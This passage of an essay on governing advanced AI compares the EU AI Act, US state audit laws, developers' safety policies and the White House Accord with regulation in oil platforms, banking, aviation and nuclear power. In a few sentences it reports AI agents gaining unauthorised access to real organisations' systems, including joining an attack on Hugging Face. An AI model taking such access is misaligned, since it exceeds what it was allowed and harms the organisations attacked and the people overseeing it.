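| Detail on general-purpose models | Experts, with developers and other groups | A code of practice that the Commission approves |

These powers have limits. For example, the Commission can add a new high-risk use only within eight areas that the Act already lists, such as education and employment. Covering an unexpected danger in another area would require a new law.

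The code of practice is the closest the Act comes to experimentalist governance. Independent experts drafted it with input from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, two months late. Developers of the most capable models promise to set the level of risk they will accept, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, report to the Commission's AI Office and regularly update their plans. Most leading American developers and France's Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

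A developer that does not sign the code has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if the code had failed. These alternatives act as a penalty default. The comparison step is weaker. The AI Office can compare developers' reports, but other developers generally see only a summary, so they have a harder time learning from one another than the tuna captains did.

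### Late standards and a late change of dates

The EU had more trouble with high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act gives their makers general duties and leaves much of the detail to standards. The Commission asked standards bodies to finish these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package.

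The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin. It moved that date to 2 December 2027. AI in products such as medical devices and toys got an extra year, until August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that Germany had chosen its central AI authority by November 2026, but the original deadline was August 2025.

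Lawmakers had left technical details to standards partly so that the Act would not need frequent changes. When the standards came late, lawmakers had to change the Act anyway. Rules that are easier to revise than a law are not necessarily quicker to write.

The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin several months after it declared the necessary standards and guidance ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version would have tied the timetable to evidence that companies could comply, but it would also have given companies involved in writing the standards a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that reason if companies believe the dates will hold. After one postponement, some may expect another, although Legal 500 advises them not to rely on it.

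The delay could effectively exempt some systems. A high-risk system on the market before the duties begin does not have to meet them until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private recruitment service launched in 2027 could remain exempt for years.

The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. It gave the AI Office power to inspect certain AI systems, and required suppliers of AI components to make written agreements with the companies that build high-risk systems from them. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban followed a scandal in early 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people.

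William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban can cover a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable result and its safeguards do not reliably prevent them. According to the Act's explanatory notes, adequate safeguards should reflect the state of the art. A provider may therefore have to do more as safety methods improve, even though the law's wording stays the same, which eases the pacing problem.

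### The first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people shortly before enforcement began.

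The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office had been very cooperative before August, but now it expected companies to have checked whether the rules applied to them, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models. These channels could reveal problems that a developer leaves out of its own reports.

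The ban on non-consensual AI-generated sexual images began on 2 December, before the Commission had finished its guidance on how to apply it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people could comment on the draft until 8 January 2027. On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

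### Telling learning from retreat

Colorado's experience shows how hard it can be to learn from a law that legislators keep changing. Its 2024 act covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that used the systems had to assess their effects. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

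The lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department may have sped up this change, but they don't fully explain it, because Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024. Legislators may also have learned something from companies' estimates of what the law would cost. But the original duties never took effect, so nobody could compare those estimates with actual costs or find out whether the assessments would reduce discrimination.

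A regulator can have good reason to weaken a rule. If it discovers that an expensive test never finds anything, it should drop the test. To judge whether a change is a retreat, it helps to know whether the regulator said in advance what would lead it to change the rule, whether it had results to go on, and whether it will still be able to detect a mistake afterwards.

| Revision | Planned in advance? | Main evidence | What happens to measurement |
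|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the Glen Canyon floods | Yes | Surveys of sand after each flood | It continues |
| Lower American limits on fine particles | Yes, through regular reviews | Health studies and a reanalysis | It continues |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | No | Late standards and authorities | Companies' duties to log and monitor start later |
| Colorado's replacement law | No | Expected costs and objections | Required assessments disappear |

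The European delay is a mixed case. Anyone could verify that the standards were late, and regulators would have learned little from enforcing duties that companies did not know how to meet. But the Act included no plan for late standards, and companies had asked for more time before the Commission proposed it. The delay also postpones the records that could show whether the rules reduce harm.

Who takes part in a revision also matters. Cosens and colleagues warn that private groups that help to govern may solve problems only for some parts of society, and they want governments to make such arrangements fair and accountable. Developers know their models in the most detail and have the most to gain from lighter duties, so a revision of the code based mainly on their advice would be hard to trust. The AI Office expects to review the code at least every two years, so by the summer of 2027. By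 then it should have complaints, whistleblower reports and developers' answers to its requests, which it can use to check whether the safety measures that companies find most burdensome are also the least useful.

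## Can companies be made to regulate themselves under supervision?

The EU's code of practice leaves developers to set the level of risk they will accept, test their own models and write their own safety plans. Regulators in other industries have long delegated such work, because a firm knows its equipment, staff and recent faults better than an inspector does, and can change a procedure without waiting for new legislation. But the firm also has a reason to overlook dangers that are expensive to fix. Delegation has worked well in some industries and failed badly in others, depending largely on what the supervisor could see and was willing to do.

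### Persuasion with a threat behind it

The American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite set out the theory of responsive regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Managers learn to hide problems from an agency that punishes every breach, and firms can easily exploit one that never punishes. Ayres and Braithwaite advised regulators to escalate only when a firm refuses to cooperate, and to return to persuasion once it cooperates. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid because regulators should use the mildest ones, at the bottom, most often. From bottom to top, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, licence suspension and licence revocation.

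A warning works only if the firm believes that ignoring it will lead to something worse. Suppose a repair costs $1 million and the penalty for refusing is $10 million. A firm that sees a 5 per cent chance of the regulator imposing the penalty expects to lose $500,000 by ignoring the warning, so it saves money by doing nothing. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is $2 million and the repair is cheaper. A severe sanction can fail for the same reason. If an agency can only send letters or close a town's one hospital, the hospital's managers can safely assume that it will keep sending letters. Intermediate sanctions give the agency a penalty it would be willing to use.

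Inspectors who meet the same managers for years may also grow too friendly with them. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and to have the power to act on it. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that if a hazard could be catastrophic, climbing the pyramid one step at a time may take too long, and the regulator has to start higher up.

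### A duty to plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) when a regulator should make firms write their own plans. Management-based regulation is for cases where prescribing a method won't work because firms differ too much for one method to suit them all, and limiting the results won't work because the regulator can't measure them.

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
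|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike | Prescribe a method or limit the results | Prescribe a method |
| Firms differ | Limit the results | Require firms to plan |

Food safety is a typical case. A cannery and a company that smokes fish face different dangers, and no inspector can test every fish for bacteria. Under American rules, each seafood company must work out where its process could go wrong, set a limit at that point, such as a minimum temperature, and keep records showing that it stayed within the limit. Inspectors then check the plan and the records.

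Some evidence suggests that planning changes what firms do. In the 1990s, 14 American states made factories study how they used toxic chemicals and plan to use less. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Lori Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 factories across the country and estimated that these laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent, even though some of the states, including Massachusetts, left factories free to ignore their own plans. But the effect faded after about six years, perhaps because factories made the easiest cuts first. The factories also reported their own releases, and did not have to report a chemical if they used less than a certain amount of it. Bennear later estimated that up to 40 per cent of the apparent fall in Massachusetts came from factories dropping below that amount.

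Advanced AI belongs in the same category as food safety because developers work in different ways and nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause a disaster. Hadfield and Clark (2023) find in *Regulatory Markets* that almost all Western rules on AI so far are management-based.

### The safety case after Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the shared pipelines, feeding the fire, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

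Since 1992 British law has required the operator of each offshore platform to write a *safety case*. The operator identifies what could cause a major accident, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, and argues that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It may not run the platform until the regulator accepts the case. This shifts the burden from the inspector, who would usually have to find a fault, to the operator, who has to show that the platform is safe. On Cullen's recommendation, the government also took responsibility for offshore safety away from its energy department, which had been promoting oil production at the same time.

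No fire on that scale has struck a British platform since, but this is only weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were already rare and equipment has improved. Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. BAE Systems, its manufacturer, had recently prepared its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and the defence ministry had accepted the safety case.

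*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) examines what a developer could argue in a safety case for AI. The simplest argument is that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. As models improve, developers will have to argue instead that their controls would stop a dangerous model, or that the model would behave well without them. Both claims are much harder to prove. Engineers can calculate how long a steel wall will withstand a fire, but they have no comparable way to calculate whether a model will behave in use as it did in tests.

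### Banks that measured their own risk

Large banks that estimated their own risks under the Basel rules had a reason to understate them, because a lower estimate let them operate with less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found signs of this in Germany. When banks used their own models, borrowers defaulted more often than the models predicted. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

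Some banks misjudged their risks even for internal purposes. The Swiss bank UBS had bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses on some of its mortgage securities, but its main risk measure treated them as fully protected, with zero risk. UBS lost almost $19 billion on American mortgages in 2007.

Supervisors had access to the banks and the legal power to restrain them, but often lacked the expertise or the will. In June 2007 the British regulator allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. Northern Rock concluded that it had more than it needed and announced a 30 per cent rise in its dividend. In September its customers queued to withdraw their money. The bank failed because it could no longer borrow, so a better model of its loans would not have saved it. But the regulator had scheduled full assessments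 of Northern Rock up to three years apart, the longest interval it used, although the bank was growing fast and depended heavily on short-term borrowing.

Julia Black's *Paradoxes and Failures* (2012) examined this style of supervision, which relied on firms being able and willing to control themselves, and on regulators being skilled enough to tell when firms were not. In a boom, many banks earned more by taking risks, and few supervisors wanted to challenge a profitable bank whose models appeared more sophisticated than their own.

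### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let a group of Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. The new aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down again. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. It could now move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6, and could act at low speed on the reading of a single sensor.

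The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this change, and pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. In October 2018 and March 2019 a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. According to a congressional investigation, Boeing conducted a survey in 2016 of employees who did the FAA's work, and 39 per cent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

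The FAA also failed to use its own power to ground the 737 MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

Delegation alone did not cause these crashes. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became far safer. Without them, it would have to hire thousands of specialists to check every part itself. But it also depended on Boeing to tell it when a minor system had become a critical one.

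### What a supervisor needs

These cases suggest four conditions for supervised self-regulation. The people who check a firm should understand its technology, have access to what the firm knows, and not depend on it for their pay. Someone outside the firm should also have the power to stop it.

| | Independent pay | Competence | Access | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea safety cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and operators need consent to start |
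| Banks' models before 2008 | Yes | Often too little | Yes | Yes, but supervisors seldom used it |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No, for much of the work | Yes | Officials missed the crucial change | Yes, but the FAA used it too late |

Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported figures just below the legal limit regardless of the true level. In an experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sometimes measured the pollution again to check the results. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories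 then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement may not all come from the change in pay.

A regulator's powers must also be credible. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Credit Suisse, a bank that collapsed in 2023. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers, those at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

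### Private regulators that compete

A government may struggle to hire enough people who understand advanced AI. Hadfield and Clark propose a market for regulators. A government would set the results it wanted and license private bodies that could show they achieved them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these bodies, which would write detailed rules, monitor the company and penalise violations. The need to keep customers would give private regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking. One might, for example, build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions for signs that the bank's AI is making mistakes.

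Legislators cannot easily turn broad aims into technical requirements, but when they leave the job to industry standards bodies, unelected people decide how to weigh safety against efficiency. To solve both problems, Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market in which elected governments would make those choices and private bodies would work out the methods.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, would have the government set targets and revoke the licence of any private regulator that missed them. Regulators would then compete on price and convenience, but not on how well they protected the public.

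That answer depends on the government being able to measure the results. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett and colleagues, 2013) found that garages in New York State passed more cars in emissions tests when they had more local competitors. The state licensed the garages, but it could not easily tell which cars should have failed. For AI, a government could probably check how often a bank's software approves fraudulent payments, since there are many payments to examine. The risk of a catastrophe is much harder to measure. If a private regulator's clients each had a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 298 company-years (0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). With ten clients, the government would need about 30 years without a catastrophe to be reasonably confident that each client's annual risk was below 1 per cent. It would have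 to judge private regulators on test results instead, and companies could learn to pass the tests.

Private regulators would also find it difficult to be independent, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making the regulators' staff sell such shares, capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry, and keeping people who recently left the industry off the regulators' boards. It also notes that Jack Clark, who proposed regulatory markets with Gillian Hadfield, co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

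### State laws on AI audits

California nearly adopted a version of this idea. The first versions of its bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have had a defence, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", if someone sued over harm the model caused. A later version weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators then removed both the defence and the certificates.

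Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" that are expert in assessing AI risks, and procedures for suspending them. A company can pay such an organisation to assess it, provided the fee does not depend on the result. But no developer has to use one, and a good assessment is only one piece of evidence in court. Removing the legal shield made the law safer, because a company can no longer gain much by finding a lenient assessor, but it also removed the main reason to hire any assessor.

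A second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with Californian law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgment, and they must disclose any important evidence they could not obtain. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit.

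Illinois went further by making audits compulsory in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety every year to check that they comply with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to state officials.

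An earlier text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has more detailed rules for auditors. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. These are useful protections, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one the next year, as the factories in Gujarat could before the experiment.

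The audit also checks only whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak plan. Even if the auditor finds a serious problem, this law doesn't allow the auditor or the state to stop the model. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's revenue for the year.

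Utah may be next. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia and his colleagues are considering compulsory audits and looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, speaking for the industry, replied that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. He has a point, because financial auditors can apply detailed accounting rules that took decades to develop, and AI safety has no equivalent yet. But the standards may develop faster once companies have to pay for audits.

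### Developers' own safety policies

Anthropic published the first major safety policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own policies, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish theirs.

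A developer can act on such a policy long before a regulator could write a rule, and it can search records that outsiders rarely see. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. But a developer can misunderstand what it sees. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026 and did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

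The greater weakness is that a company can rewrite its policy when following it puts the company at a disadvantage. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, because a company that pauses alone loses ground while the danger from its competitors remains. But the promise then lapses in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to take risks.

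California's SB 53 makes large AI developers follow the policies they publish, and Illinois will do so from 2028. Both states let a developer weaken its policy if it publishes and explains the change. Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) proposed a stricter system, in which companies would write their own rules but the government would have to approve them before enforcing them. The North Sea regulator has this power of approval over safety cases, but neither state has it over AI developers' policies.

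### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

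Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton can ask the companies whether they have appointed their auditors, but the accord gives him no penalty to impose if they have not. The accord therefore has only the lowest step of the pyramid. Voluntary promises can still work if companies expect that breaking them will lead to a stricter law. The Democrats' victory in November made that threat somewhat more believable.

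### Who outside a laboratory can stop anything?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise. The announcements were part of a wider debate about slowing AI development. Embedded evaluators could see much more than testers who only receive a finished model, and might notice problems before release.

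Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but think the comparison makes it look stronger than it is. Bank supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay, have known steps for escalating a concern, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. The evaluators would work in the company's building but have none of these advantages. In October 2026 the researchers found no laboratory that had explained who outside the company could stop anything.

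Evaluators may also depend on developers in less obvious ways. The California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 worth of access to AI models that OpenAI provided free. METR's tools included a model from the same family as the agents that had joined the attack. There is no sign that this distorted the investigation, but an evaluator without free access would need a large budget, and a model may be poor at spotting faults it shares with related models.

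| Arrangement | Who pays the checkers | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer, whatever the result | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Nothing |
| California's verification organisations | The company that hires them | What the company agrees to show | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, as of October 2026 | No independent funding announced | About as much as an employee | Nothing announced |
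| The European Commission's AI Office | The public | Documents and the model itself | Sales in Europe |

The last row is an exception to the researchers' bleak conclusion, because a developer that wants European customers has to take the Commission's power seriously. But this power probably has little effect on a model that an American company is still training or uses only internally. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, an American business group, wants the US government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

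Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving evaluators a similar power by contract, without waiting for a law. Participating laboratories would pay into a fund, from which an independent body would pay the evaluators. An evaluator who disagreed with a laboratory could take the matter to a named manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a certain level of capability or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

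The precedent offered for supervised self-regulation is the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread about them and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. The other members had a strong interest in acting because a panic at one bank could spread to the rest. AI laboratories do not need one another in this way. A laboratory that disliked an evaluator's decision could leave the agreement and carry on training, unless its customers, its investors or a government made leaving worse for it than stopping training.

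## Can a dangerous technology be governed by learning from its accidents?

AI developers tightened their testing procedures in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. Many industries have become safer in much the same way, by investigating failures and changing whatever allowed them. This works only if the early accidents are small enough to survive and people report them honestly. Scholars of organisations disagree about whether any amount of learning can prevent the worst accidents in a complex system.

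### How aviation uses its near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were free to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

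The FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and circulates the lessons without naming anyone. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional mistake usually escapes an FAA penalty, unless the mistake led to an accident. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The Board does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises pilots.

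Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Reporting does not explain the whole decline, because engines and navigation equipment also improved. Aviation is also unusually well suited to learning from failure, since airlines make millions of similar flights a year and a crash leaves the rest of the industry intact to study it.

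### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that learning from accidents has a limit. In some systems, which he called interactively complex, faults can affect one another through connections that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. If such a system is also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next, small faults will eventually combine and spread before anyone understands them, however good the managers are. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

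His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Operators judged from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

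The relief valve was a safety device, and the company had added the light after the same valve failed a year earlier. Perrow thought safeguards often cause trouble like this, because each is another part that can fail or mislead. Suppose a pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. An independent backup cuts the chance of both failing to 0.01 per cent. But suppose each backup has a 0.1 per cent chance of disabling all the pumps, for example by starting a fire. The chance of losing every pump is then about 0.11 per cent with one backup and 0.2 per cent with two, so adding the second makes the plant more dangerous.

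Perrow did not think reorganisation could solve the problem. Operators who face an unfamiliar combination of faults need freedom to investigate and improvise, but a failure that spreads in seconds requires everyone to follow rehearsed instructions immediately. He believed no organisation could do both well. He therefore recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whose accidents could be catastrophic, while accepting and improving chemical plants and aircraft.

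A simpler explanation for Three Mile Island is ordinary management failure. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was not damaged, because it was running at low power and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident in March 1979. Andrew Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that such failures explain the accident without Perrow's theory. American nuclear companies seem to have drawn a similar lesson, because within a year of the accident they founded an institute to share warnings and inspect one another's plants.

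### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ought to have had frequent accidents but did not. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described several in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), including air-traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier's crew launches and lands jets in quick succession on a crowded deck, close to fuel and bombs. Serious accidents are rare, even though many of the sailors are very young and a large share of the crew leaves every year.

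La Porte and Consolini answer Perrow directly by explaining that authority on a carrier changes with the situation. Routine decisions follow rank, but when the pace increases, whoever knows the task best decides. The crew rehearses fixed procedures for emergencies. The same organisation can therefore improvise at one moment and follow a set procedure at another. Several people also watch each operation, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks dangerous.

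Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, described the habits behind such records in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Reliable organisations treat a small error as a possible sign of a larger problem, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. They also practise recovering from mistakes and defer to expertise over rank. In one of their examples, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and they publicly commended the sailor the next day. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar practice at Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop it and nobody may punish them for it.

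The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so it is hard to tell which habits matter. The Navy can also afford spare staff and constant training, whereas a company under pressure from competitors may not want to pay for them. Aircraft carriers became reliable partly through disaster. After a fire on the *Forrestal* killed 134 sailors in 1967, the Navy overhauled its firefighting training.

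### Nuclear weapons as a test of both theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident, so high reliability seemed likely. Sagan found a long series of close calls in military records, although there had been no accidental nuclear war or nuclear explosion.

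One false alarm occurred on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights, to stop them.

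Another involved a safeguard, a bomber that the US Air Force kept flying near its early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, in the 1960s. If the station stopped transmitting, the crew could tell commanders whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or its communications had failed. In January 1968 the bomber on duty, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both, as they would in a real attack. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered this possibility.

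Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that the armed forces learned less from accidents than they should have, because commanders protected their reputations by blaming junior staff or keeping incidents secret. But supporters of the high-reliability view can point out that in each case somebody or something stopped the sequence of events. The lack of an accidental war does not settle the matter, because even if the chance had been 1 per cent a year, there would have been a 64 per cent chance of avoiding one for 45 years (0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.64).

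The main objection to Perrow's theory is that it is hard to prove wrong. Perrow said that accidents were inevitable in certain systems but not how often to expect them. A yearly risk of one in 100 gives a 63 per cent chance of an accident within a century, while one in 10,000 gives about 1 per cent, yet both make an accident inevitable in the very long run. If an accident happens, it seems to confirm the theory, and if none does, a supporter can say that it is still to come. Analysts also tend to judge how complex a system is after learning how it failed. Frederick Wolf (2001) avoided this by devising a measure of complexity for American oil refineries. He found that the more complex ones reported more accidental chemical releases, though they probably also had more equipment that could leak. Perrow's narrower claim, that a safeguard can create a new way for a system to fail, has much better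 support.

### Trial and error, or precaution?

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that if people cannot foresee every accident, they might do better to prepare for recovery. He contrasted anticipation, preventing hazards before they appear, with resilience, the ability to cope with harm and recover. Money spent preventing the wrong hazard is unavailable when a different one arrives. Wildavsky also thought that the same activity often causes both safety and harm. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the day, so someone who avoided the first risk would lose the larger benefit.

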